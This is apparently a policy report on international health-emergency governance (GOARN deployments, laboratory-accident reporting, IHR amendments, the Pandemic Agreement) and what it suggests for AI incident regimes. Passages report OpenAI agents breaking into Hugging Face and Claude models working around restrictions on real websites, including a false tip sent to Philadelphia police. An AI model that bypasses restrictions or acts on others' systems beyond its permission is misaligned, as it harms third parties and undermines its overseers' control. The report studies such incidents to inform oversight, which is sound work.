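Limiting the head of an AI emergency body to one term would remove one reason for them to please governments. But Margaret Chan's final term at the WHO suggests that this is not enough, and that the choice of when to convene the experts matters as much. Members could require the experts to meet within a day if a developer reports stolen model weights or a set number of governments ask. Nobody could then call the meeting a hostile act by the head. The rules could also require the head to publish reasons for deciding against an alert.

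The experts advising on AI emergencies should publish their advice on each criterion, including any disagreement. The mpox committee did this in 2022, so outsiders could judge whether Tedros was right to overrule it. The experts would have to withhold some technical details until developers had fixed the weakness involved. WHO was at first reluctant to name the members of its 2009 influenza committee, which fed suspicion about their advice. Secrecy about members would do more damage in AI, because many of the best-qualified people work or have worked for developers, and the public would want to know their financial interests. Mullen and colleagues also recommend including lawyers because committees often misapplied the legal test, and an AI panel would need them for the same reason.

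The volunteer group's criteria for AI incidents already separate an alert from a full escalation. Experience with hunger and terrorism warnings suggests that an alert will help only if it requires specific actions. It could require developers of similar models to search their systems for the same problem and keep their logs. An alert could lapse after a week unless the body renewed it, so that it did not stay in force for years. The body should also be free to go straight to a full escalation, because an AI system could attack computers in many countries within hours.

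## Who sends help, and could AI have similar teams?

A country with a serious outbreak may lack people who can investigate it, and an alert does not supply them. The country can ask for specialists through the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which WHO founded in April 2000 with 60 institutions. By the end of 2024 the network had more than 310 partners, including health ministries, public health institutes, universities, UN agencies and charities. According to *GOARN*, a page from WHO's staff manual, a committee of 20 partner representatives and one WHO official governs the network, and a team at WHO headquarters runs it from day to day. The experts are on loan from their regular employers.

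### From request to arrival

The affected country and WHO first work out what help the country needs. WHO then sends the partners a request that describes the outbreak, the skills required and the likely length of the mission. A designated person at each institution looks for suitable staff and offers them through an online platform. WHO briefs the chosen experts and arranges their travel. *Twenty-four years of response* (Salmon and Effler, 2025) gives the usual stay as four to six weeks.

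The employer keeps paying the expert's salary and finds someone to cover the work at home. WHO pays for an economy-class flight, living costs and basic insurance. WHO's *Important information on Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) Missions* (2018) sets out these terms, which include a consultant's contract with a nominal value of one dollar.

That contract makes WHO responsible for the expert during the mission. The expert joins WHO's team, reports to its country office and must put that office's rules above the employer's. The UN's security department has to approve the trip. In 2018 the insurance paid up to $50,000 for an accident or emergency illness, including at most $10,000 for medical evacuation.

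The host country's health ministry leads the work and controls the hospitals, laboratories and patient records. An expert without access to these could do little, which is one practical reason why WHO needs the country's consent. WHO also has no legal right to enter without that consent, as China's obstruction of the SARS investigators showed.

### Twenty-four years of missions

Between 2000 and 2024, GOARN sent 3,635 experts to 184 operations in 118 countries and territories. That is about 20 experts per operation, for an average of 33 days each.

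Salmon and Effler report 408 deployments to, from or within WHO's Western Pacific region, half of them for epidemiology and surveillance and another 53 for laboratory work. During the SARS outbreak, 78 experts went to China, Singapore and Vietnam, 56 of them from other parts of the world. Institutions in the region sent 54 people to help with the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014, mostly to Sierra Leone and Liberia. There were 89 deployments for COVID-19, although *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network deployments during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the pandemic made it much harder to send people quickly.

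These figures cover only the number of people sent, not how long a country waited for them or whether they shortened the outbreak. Salmon also works for WHO's regional office, which helps run the network.

### Ebola in 2026

WHO (2026) reported delivering 11.5 tonnes of supplies from Kinshasa, Dakar and Nairobi within 72 hours of Congo declaring the outbreak on 15 May. WHO and the Congolese health ministry also sent more than 35 responders. WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 15* (2026), which covers the period to 23 August, lists GOARN among many organisations providing experts, laboratory support and logistics, so GOARN's share of the work is hard to separate from theirs.

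Together these organisations solved the laboratory problem that had delayed the discovery of the outbreak. The number of laboratories testing for the virus rose from two to 22, which could together test more than 3,000 samples a day when only 400 to 500 were arriving. In August, several provinces were still short of ambulances, and none of the six affected health zones in Haut-Uélé province had a standard Ebola treatment centre. WHO had $11.4 million of supplies in its pipeline, of which only 42% by value had arrived, though most of the rest was on its way.

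By November, nearly 100 partners were working in the affected areas, according to *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), a joint statement by Africa CDC and the UN. They had brought several of the epidemic's first centres under control, including Mongbwalu, but Congo was still recording 400 to 500 new cases a week. The response had trained more than 17,000 community health workers. GOARN sent out about a fifth as many experts worldwide over 24 years, so it can supply scarce skills but not most of the staff.

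WHO called rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. The joint statement reported more than 80 attacks on health care since the outbreak began. One attack, at Cantine-Aloya, killed 66 civilians, including three health workers. Health teams lost track of three confirmed patients and more than 1,000 people exposed to the virus. In August the rebel alliance AFC/M23 restricted movement between its territory and the affected areas under government control. GOARN's experts probably cannot help much in such places, because they can travel only where the UN clears them to go.

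Funding was also uncertain. The United States, Britain, Germany and the Gates Foundation pledged support early on, but on 28 May Africa CDC alleged that pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million in a week, according to Think Global Health. In November the joint statement said that paying frontline workers late was causing tension and slowing the response. Aid cuts may have contributed, but late pay is also common in emergencies with enough money.

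Most of the danger falls on local staff. By 23 August the virus had infected 155 health workers in Congo and killed 45. Foreign doctors were at risk too. WHO (2026) reported that the traveller who carried the virus to France was a doctor who had treated patients in Ituri for five weeks.

### Borrowed people, short stays

GOARN depends heavily on rich countries. Of the 182 deployments that brought people to the Western Pacific from other regions, 172 came from North America and western Europe. The 39 deployments from the Philippines don't contradict this, because all of those people worked for WHO's own office in Manila. UN Bonn's *Two Decades Tackling Global Health Emergencies Together* reports that institutions in WHO's European region had supplied almost 900 of the first 2,300 experts worldwide.

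The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent 38 people to the Western Pacific, almost as many as WHO's regional office did. The United States has since left WHO, so the network may not be able to count on CDC staff in future.

Borrowing staff also works worst when many countries need them at once, because a public health institute is unlikely to lend its epidemiologists during its own epidemic. Parry, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Outbreak response capacity of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, studied partners in two WHO regions and warned that support for international responses may stay limited unless countries strengthen their own outbreak capacity. The Western Pacific now has 94 partner institutions. In 2026, they had supplied nine experts for six missions by September, according to WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026).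 That is a small number for so many institutions, though there may have been few requests.

Employers accept short stays more easily, but short stays make the response harder. Contacts of an Ebola patient need watching for 21 days, so an expert who stays six weeks can follow contacts through at most two such periods. Filling one post for the first six months of the 2026 epidemic would have taken about five people in turn, each of whom had to learn the place and the local language of the response. *Strengthening regional preparedness and surge workforce* (Salmon, 2024) describes every deployment as a chance to train local staff. That is plausible for teaching a laboratory method, but less so for teaching someone to run a provincial surveillance system.

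### Help for victims and investigations at developers

No international body has a mandate to send experts after an AI incident. Gomez and colleagues drew up escalation criteria to determine when other countries should mobilise, but the criteria don't specify who would go or what they would be allowed to do.

Some of the work would resemble GOARN's. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network or a power company, the victims might need specialists to restore their systems, preserve the evidence and find out how the agent got in. The damage would be in the country that asked for help, and its government could give a team access. At their 2026 meeting, GOARN's partners in the Western Pacific named cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure as one of three priorities for building up expertise. They had in mind threats to systems such as healthcare networks, and examining an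 AI model would take different expertise.

Finding out why an AI agent caused an emergency is harder, because the developer's records may be in a different country. If an agent running on servers in California shut down part of Kenya's power grid, Kenya could invite a team, but the team would get the records only if the company cooperated or an American law required it to share them.

METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took about as long as a GOARN mission or a little longer, so outsiders can do this work in a reasonable time. But OpenAI had invited METR, and a company with more to hide could refuse to let investigators in.

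### Logs and model weights

Investigators would need logs of what the system did and what its users asked for. They would also need to run the version of the model that caused the incident, sometimes with its safeguards off, to see whether it did the same thing again.

Investigators could work on the developer's own servers, and should not take the model's weights away. Burundi could safely send samples to a laboratory in Kinshasa, but sending a dangerous model's weights to a foreign institute would create another copy that someone could steal. The investigators would need to choose which logs to read and which tests to run, because the company's staff could otherwise leave out logs from the relevant week without anyone noticing.

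Such a right has to come from national law. Britain's proposed inspection clause could be a starting point, but the right would have to extend to an international team. The law would also have to protect people whose conversations are in the logs, for example by limiting who may read the logs and requiring the team to delete its copies.

### Security clearance

GOARN's experts need a medical check, two online security courses and permission to travel. These requirements don't test whether someone can be trusted with state secrets. A team investigating a model that had helped with a biological weapon would read the instructions the model gave, and one investigating an attack on a power grid would learn about weaknesses that engineers had not yet repaired. Governments would want to vet team members first, and they often give little weight to each other's clearances.

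Vetting takes far longer than an emergency allows, so it has to happen in advance. China's unopened secret report on SARS was a smaller case of the same problem. A group of governments that trust each other could agree on a list of experts they have all cleared. The United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's investigators at their leading developers. They might accept experts from a third country, such as Singapore, though perhaps not with full access.

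### Experts with no stake in the result

GOARN admits only non-profit institutions, which pay the salaries of the staff they send. Both rules work because a university in Melbourne gains nothing if an outbreak in Fiji turns out to be serious. In AI, many of the people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them. An investigator from the developer concerned would be examining colleagues, and one from a competitor would be reading a rival's secrets while still being paid by their own company.

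An AI team would therefore have to draw on national AI institutes, universities and non-profit evaluators such as METR, and pay them from a common fund. It should exclude anyone who holds shares in the developer or has recently worked there. Former employees of other companies could be useful if they disclosed their interests. The pool would be small, since GOARN started with 60 institutions, several times the number of national AI institutes. An institute that lent its best testers for six weeks would also have trouble doing its own work.

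GOARN's rules on publishing would also need to change. Its experts must clear any scientific paper with WHO and the team managing the response, and the incident manager approves their mission reports. This is a reasonable condition of access for people who have come to help a health ministry, but an AI investigator has to be free to reach a conclusion that the developer dislikes. The developer could have a short period to fix a weakness before publication and could ask the team to remove details that would help an attacker, but it should have no say over the findings.

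Someone must also be liable if an investigator leaks a model's weights or damages a system during a test. WHO's insurance covers harm to the expert. An AI company would probably want to know who would pay for its own losses before giving an investigator access to its servers.

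## Are laboratory accidents reported, and what does that suggest for AI developers?

A developer whose AI system causes an incident is in much the same position as a laboratory that loses a pathogen, because in both cases the people who know first have the most to lose by reporting it. Laboratories have had such accidents for more than a century, so their record is a fair guide to what developers are likely to report.

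### What laboratories must report

The IHR place their duties on governments, so laboratories have no direct duty to report to WHO. A government must report an accident only if it passes the Annex 2 test. A single case of SARS or smallpox always passes, even if a scientist caught it at work. An accident in which a technician pricks a finger on a contaminated needle but stays healthy almost never does.

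National rules can go further because they apply directly to laboratories. American laboratories that work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous, must report thefts, losses and releases to a federal programme, and must report some accidents within 24 hours. Canada also requires laboratories to report incidents with human pathogens, including many that harm nobody. No international body collects reports of this kind, so WHO may never learn of an accident that stays inside one country.

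### What the public counts leave out

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists 309 laboratory infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes, found by searching journals, databases and news reports. About 77% of the infections were in the United States, where a single *Salmonella* outbreak among students and laboratory staff accounted for 109. The US share is probably high because the country does a great deal of research and outsiders can request government records about it, not because its laboratories are that much more careless than others.

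The total also depends on how widely researchers search. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, extended the search to 2024 and found 712 infections. The three extra years are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Canada allows a better check because reporting is compulsory there. Blacksell and colleagues' worldwide review found three Canadian infections in 22 years of public reports. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in those six years alone, so the review can have included at most a third of them.

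Compulsory systems also bring in accidents that turn out to be harmless. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 928 reports between 2016 and 2022. Someone had definitely been exposed to a pathogen or toxin in 361 cases, and nobody had in 355. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013), American laboratories sent the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread further.

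Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, list 71 events involving especially dangerous pathogens, including deliberate releases, and regard that number as a lower bound. Many of these events became known only because campaigners had requested university records. A review of medical papers had found just three of the 71, but it covered only American workplaces over ten years, so the comparison understates how often doctors publish such events.

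### SARS in three laboratories

In the year after the SARS epidemic ended, researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus in their laboratories. The 1969 International Health Regulations, which were still in force, did not require governments to report SARS to WHO.

The Singapore patient, a 27-year-old who worked on West Nile virus, was the only person who fell ill. The laboratory also held live SARS virus, and investigators found both viruses in one specimen. An 11-member panel that included experts from WHO and the United States identified several poor laboratory practices. WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003) records that Singapore released the panel's full report 16 days after tests confirmed the infection.

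In Taipei the patient himself caused the delay. On 6 December 2003 a 44-year-old military scientist, whom officials identified only as Lieutenant Colonel Chan, found a torn rubbish bag leaking in his laboratory. He put it on a cart, apparently thinking that the virus inside was no longer infectious. He flew to Singapore the next day and developed a fever on 10 December, the day he returned. He then stayed at home until 16 December. His father said that Chan suspected SARS early on but did not want to panic the public or disgrace Taiwan, the Associated Press reported. More than 100 people in Taiwan and Singapore had to quarantine, and none caught the disease. An investigator said that nobody should blame Chan, who had a very heavy workload. But officials would not say whether they would discipline him for his laboratory work or the delay, according to the Taipei Times (2003), and that is unlikely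 to have encouraged other scientists to report a fever.

The Beijing accident was the only one of the three that started an outbreak. Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology fell ill in late March and mid-April 2004. One of them, a postgraduate student, infected her mother, a doctor, who died on 19 April. A hospital nurse also caught the virus, and investigators linked five more cases to her. According to WHO, patients passed through seven hospitals before anyone suspected SARS, and two of them travelled long distances by train. China reported the outbreak on 22 April, about four weeks after the first researcher fell ill, and closed the institute the next day. Nine people caught SARS, and nearly 700 people in Beijing went into isolation or quarantine.

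WHO's investigators later concluded that the most likely source was virus that staff had tried to inactivate. Nobody had tested whether the method worked before staff used the material in an ordinary laboratory. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004) reproduces WHO's findings that two more workers from that laboratory had similar illnesses in early February, and that tests months later found SARS antibodies in their blood. The institute therefore probably had its first infections about eleven weeks before China reported any. A stricter duty to report would not have helped, because nobody seems to have recognised those two cases at the time.

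On 1 July China punished five senior officials of its disease control centre, including the director, Li Liming. *Officials punished for SARS virus leak* (Zhang, 2004) quotes the vice-premier as saying they should take responsibility for the outbreak. The institute's practices deserved criticism, but punishing managers for an accident, and not specifically for hiding one, gives other managers a reason to hope that their own accidents go unnoticed.

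WHO did not know which laboratories held the SARS virus. After the Taipei case, it asked countries to list them, according to UN News' *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS*. Six months later, a WHO official told Fleck, in *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain*, that it was impossible to know how many laboratories had the virus.

### The Lanzhou leak

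The 2019 leak in Lanzhou, in north-western China, took longer to become known and affected far more people. In July and August, a state-owned plant there used expired disinfectant while making animal vaccines against brucellosis. The disease causes fever, joint pain and headaches and can become chronic. Live *Brucella* bacteria escaped in the plant's waste gas, and the wind carried them to a nearby veterinary research institute.

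The first sign of trouble came on 28 November, when two students at the institute tested positive for antibodies to the bacteria, according to *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*. By 25 December, 181 of 671 samples from students and staff had tested positive. Thirteen people in Heilongjiang, a province in the far north-east, also tested positive after working at the institute in August.

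The published figures rose for another year. In September 2020, city health officials reported 3,245 infections and 1,401 more people who had tested as early positives, according to *China lab leak infects thousands with bacterial disease* (Medical Xpress, 2020). *Brucellosis outbreak in China* (Fuchs, 2020) put the total above 6,000 in early November, and by the end of that month 10,528 residents had tested positive. Most of them may never have felt ill. Only one of the 181 people with antibodies at the institute had symptoms, so Blacksell and colleagues probably overstate the harm when they list all 10,528 as cases.

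Under Annex 2, two students with antibodies would not have required a report to WHO. Several thousand infections around one factory probably would have, even though officials found no evidence of spread between people, because the event was by then serious and unusual. An accident can therefore become reportable months after it happens, as continued testing finds more infections.

Late or misleading official statements are common after laboratory leaks. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 leaks since 1901 and examines seven of the best documented, including Lanzhou. In another of the seven, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only 13 years later. Governments are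 also slow to announce natural outbreaks, so a delay is weak evidence of a leak, including in the continuing dispute over the origin of COVID-19.

### Why staff keep quiet

Honest reports of laboratory accidents usually describe someone's mistake. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections they found to procedural errors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019) puts the share due to human error at 79% in a separate set of American incidents from 2009 to 2015.

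Manheim and Lewis find that people at every level have reasons not to report accidents. Workers expect blame even if they took every precaution, laboratories may lose funding, and the governments that pay for the research worry about their reputation. After the Lanzhou leak, 3,244 people signed compensation agreements, and a company that expects claims on that scale also has a financial reason to say as little as possible. Silence can also attract publicity. In 2004, workers at Boston University caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, from a dangerous strain they had mistaken for a harmless one. The press took an interest mainly because the university had illegally delayed its report.

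Some laboratory accidents go unreported because nobody knows they happened. Many laboratory infections have no obvious cause, and some are discovered only because routine blood tests find antibodies in a worker who never felt ill.

In an anonymous survey covering 2007 to 2012, staff at Belgian laboratories reported between 74 and 95 infections in addition to the three already public. Between 19 and 26 of them involved more dangerous pathogens, such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies. Nobody could check the answers, and many respondents worked in clinical laboratories, where staff handle patients' samples all day. Still, the gap between the reported and public cases is too large to dismiss. Anonymity also meant that nobody could go back and ask what happened, and Manheim and Lewis had to leave the Belgian cases off their own list because the survey gave too little detail.

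Aviation avoids this problem by making reports confidential instead of anonymous. Since 1976, NASA has collected accounts of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. Its analysts can call the person who filed a report for details before deleting their name, and the aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish accidental rule-breaking. International rules similarly require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, as Gomez and colleagues note.

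### Deadlines for AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, also requires developers of advanced AI models to report incidents.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
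|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| First report | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
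| Later reports | Updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | No fixed schedule |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |

The AI Act has a separate rule for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers report to the national regulator, generally within 15 days.

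SB 53 does some of what the laboratories' experience suggests. It protects employees who report serious dangers, and it lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. But the state can also fine a developer for breaking its own published safety rules, so an honest report may supply the evidence for a penalty. Neither law has a scheme like NASA's, in which the body that collects reports has no power to punish.

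*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter system for the United States, partly modelled on the country's laboratory rules. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. This would cover near misses, which present laws mostly leave out. But developers could write claims so vague that few events would contradict them. The proposal also differs from laboratory reporting because it deals with models in public use, whereas laboratory accidents happen before anything is meant to leave the building.

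### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

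In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

Neither the EU's rules nor SB 53 would probably have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the tip did not disrupt any critical infrastructure. The disclosure is therefore a reasonable test of what a developer will volunteer. In some ways Anthropic did well, publishing embarrassing details about its own product and stopping the practice that had caused the trouble. But it also chose which cases to describe and judged their harm itself, and outsiders cannot check either decision. Calling the harm "minimal"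 is fair for a tip that the police had marked as spam, but if a detective had believed it, an innocent person might have become a suspect.

The delay is harder to judge because the police complaint covers both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to pass the news on. A shorter deadline would have cut only the second part, since both the code and SB 53 count from when the developer learns of an incident. The nearest parallel is the two Beijing researchers who fell ill in February 2004, whose infections were eventually found through blood tests. A developer could similarly search the logs of every evaluation that has internet access, about once a week, for actions on other people's systems, and then tell the owner of the affected site within a day. The owner may have no other way to find out, because a police officer who deletes a spam message has no reason to suspect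 that it came from an AI company's test.

Voluntary disclosure also puts the more open company at a disadvantage. A developer that searches its logs and publishes what it finds looks worse than one that never searched, much as public counts make the United States seem to have most of the world's laboratory infections. If the law required every large developer to search and report in the same way, a company would no longer look worse merely for having searched.

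## What did states change after COVID-19, and why did the United States refuse?

After COVID-19, WHO's members set out to make the first major changes to the IHR since 2005, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong. Richer governments mostly blamed slow and incomplete reporting. Many poorer ones had shared samples and data, then waited for vaccines that richer countries had bought in advance. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Negotiators worked on two texts: amendments to the IHR and a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. The United States had pushed for the amendments, but it later rejected them and withdrew from the treaty talks.

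### Silence counts as consent

Unlike treaties, amendments to the IHR need no ratification. Once the World Health Assembly adopts a change, the Director-General notifies all States Parties, and any state that does nothing before the deadline has accepted it. A state may instead reject the change, or accept it with a reservation that excludes or modifies certain parts. A late rejection has no effect, but a state can withdraw a rejection at any time.

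Until 2022, states had 18 months to object to amendments, which took effect 24 months after states were notified of them. In May 2022 the Assembly cut these periods to 10 and 12 months. The United States had wanted six. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the shorter deadlines and so kept the old ones. Slovakia's government said it needed the time because some of the larger amendments then under discussion might conflict with its constitution.

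Tedros notified states of the 2024 amendments on 19 September 2024. Most had until 19 July 2025 to reject them, and the new text took effect two months later for more than 180 countries. By contrast, the Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect and still binds no country a year and a half after its adoption.

The opt-out rule is fast, but it gives parliaments little time. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments, seven of them because they had not finished their domestic approval procedures, which in most cases meant a vote in parliament. The seven were Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines. Germany wrote that it "greatly regrets" having to reject a text it supported. Most of the seven promised to withdraw their rejections once they finished those procedures.

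The shorter deadline probably caused some of these rejections, but the Netherlands still had the old 18 months and told WHO that even this was not enough. France, Ireland, South Africa and several other states accepted the text but used a clause that gives a state up to a year after the amendments take effect to adjust its laws.

Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have refused for political reasons, mainly a belief that the rules interfere with national sovereignty. In their formal letters to WHO, Argentina cited legal, institutional and budgetary implications, Israel cited "the continuation of the current circumstances", and Italy and the United States gave no reason. These four are less likely to change their minds soon.

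### What each side got in 2024

The United States opened the negotiations in January 2022 with a broad package of proposals. These would have let WHO act on unofficial reports without first consulting the government concerned, given states 48 hours to accept or refuse WHO's offer of help, and created a committee to monitor compliance. The Biden administration preferred strengthening the IHR to negotiating a new treaty, which it initially opposed.

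Other governments then sent in their own proposals, bringing the total to more than 300. Many developing countries wanted guaranteed access to vaccines and medicines, help to manufacture them, and a fund to pay for the core capacities that the IHR had required of them since 2007. Phelan and Gostin write that the talks were close to collapse before the Assembly adopted a much smaller set of changes on 1 June 2024, the last day of its meeting.

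Neither side got its main demands. The richer states gained the pandemic emergency, the National IHR Authority and slightly stronger wording on when WHO should warn other countries about a government that refuses its help. Negotiators dropped the 48-hour limit. The United States and the European Union wanted the new committee to examine whether states complied, but African governments got one that can only advise and assist.

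Poorer states gained a reference to "equity and solidarity" in the principles of the IHR, duties for WHO on access to medical supplies, and a mechanism for coordinating finance instead of the fund they had wanted. Most of the work on supplies falls on WHO, and critics point out that it was already doing much of it. Governments must help only "subject to applicable law and available resources", which a reluctant finance ministry could easily use as a reason not to help.

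The bargain did little to limit border restrictions, although fear of them is one of the main reasons governments delay reports. Negotiators discussed tightening Article 43, which lets states impose border measures stricter than WHO advises, but they agreed only that the Director-General may help governments settle their disagreements. A country facing travel bans, as South Africa did in 2021, would still have little protection.

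### Indonesia's flu samples

The Pandemic Agreement covers the hardest issue, which is that countries where new diseases appear supply the samples, but companies elsewhere use them to make products and sell them to whoever can pay.

Indonesia made the sharing of virus samples an international dispute in early 2007. Its doctors had been sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratory network, which passed viruses on to researchers and vaccine makers. The government stopped sending them when it learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. At the time, Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, and its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that Indonesians could not expect to afford a vaccine made from their own virus.

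Other governments answered that withholding the samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists could not see how the virus was changing. Some argued that Indonesia was breaking the IHR, but that was doubtful because the Regulations call for public health information, such as laboratory results, and do not clearly require states to hand over a virus.

After four years of negotiations, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Companies that receive these flu viruses from the network sign contracts with WHO. Vaccine makers, for example, can promise to donate part of their production during a pandemic. Manufacturers that use the network also help pay for it. But the framework covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential, so it did not apply to COVID-19.

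### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. In this legally binding treaty, governments promise to strengthen prevention, spread the manufacture of medical products more widely and share technology on agreed terms. The treaty relies on the Director-General's decisions under the IHR instead of setting up its own alert system.

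Article 12 of the treaty extends the idea behind the influenza framework to other dangerous pathogens. Governments would share samples and genetic sequences quickly, and manufacturers that joined the system would set aside a share of what they made. In a pandemic emergency, the target is for WHO to receive 20% of their production as it is made, with at least half donated and the rest sold at affordable prices. Negotiators could not agree on how this should work, so they left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. States cannot sign the treaty until the Assembly has adopted the annex.

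The first deadline, May 2026, passed without a deal, and the Assembly gave negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, describes two competing designs that negotiators discussed in July. In both, WHO would coordinate a network of laboratories, and users would accept binding terms. Each sample and any sequence made from it would carry the same identifier, so officials could trace a vaccine back to the country that supplied the virus.

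The designs differ on who controls the data. Under the African countries' "federated model", samples and raw data would stay with the country or region that supplied them. A manufacturer would need an access agreement with that supplier and a contract with WHO on benefits. The European Union's "hybrid model" would connect existing laboratories and databases through shared rules and offer several ways to get access.

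Countries also disagree on when a company's obligations should start. In December 2025, more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts that would apply from the moment of access. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that this could slow research, burden small companies and encourage scientists to get their sequences elsewhere. The last risk is real because sequences are easy to copy. Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports Pakistan's reply that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. Pakistan's delegate argued that countries would share more readily if they could see what they got in return.

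Negotiators have not even settled which pathogens the system would cover. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the draft discussed in September covered any pathogen that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency, and that negotiators still had to decide whether to exclude influenza. WHO has twice found that the Ebola epidemic of 2026 is not a pandemic emergency, so manufacturers and governments could argue over whether the system would cover the Bundibugyo virus.

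The latest round of talks ended on 13 November. Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The target is adoption at the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, said during the round that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic, which is much the same complaint it made in 2007.

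### How the United States left

Donald Trump first gave notice of withdrawal from WHO in July 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled it on taking office in January 2021. The Biden administration proposed its IHR amendments a year later and joined the consensus that adopted the final version in June 2024.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. In the same order, he ended American participation in the Pandemic Agreement talks and declared that neither the agreement nor the amendments would bind the country.

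The amendments would have taken effect automatically for the United States unless it formally refused them. WHO received the rejection on 17 July 2025, two days before the deadline. The State Department and the health department announced it the next day, according to Reuters' *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). The US withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, after a year's notice.

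The opt-out rule helped make this reversal possible, because one administration negotiated the text and the deadline for refusing it fell six months into the next. If the Assembly had adopted the six-month objection period that American negotiators first proposed, the deadline would have been in March 2025. The new administration could still have met it, but with much less time to study the text.

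### The reasons and the replies

In the withdrawal order, Trump accused WHO of mishandling COVID-19 and other crises, failing to reform and lacking independence from its member states. He also complained that China paid WHO almost 90% less than the United States did, despite having a far larger population.

The complaint about COVID-19 has some basis. China told WHO little in the first weeks, and WHO was slow to say how it had learned of the outbreak and declared an emergency only after two committee meetings. But WHO had no power to enter China or compel an answer, and leaving the organisation does not give anyone that power. The 2022 American proposals would have done more than withdrawal to address the problem.

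The comparison with China is accurate but misleading. The United States contributed about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023 combined, and China about $160 million. Only about $220 million of the American money was compulsory dues, which WHO sets mainly according to national income. The rest was voluntary, so the United States could have closed most of the gap without leaving. Since then, a new scale has raised China's share of the dues to about 20%, close to the American 22%.

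In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. rejected the amendments, saying the text was vague, lacked adequate public input, and could let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. Kennedy also warned that the amendments would encourage censorship.

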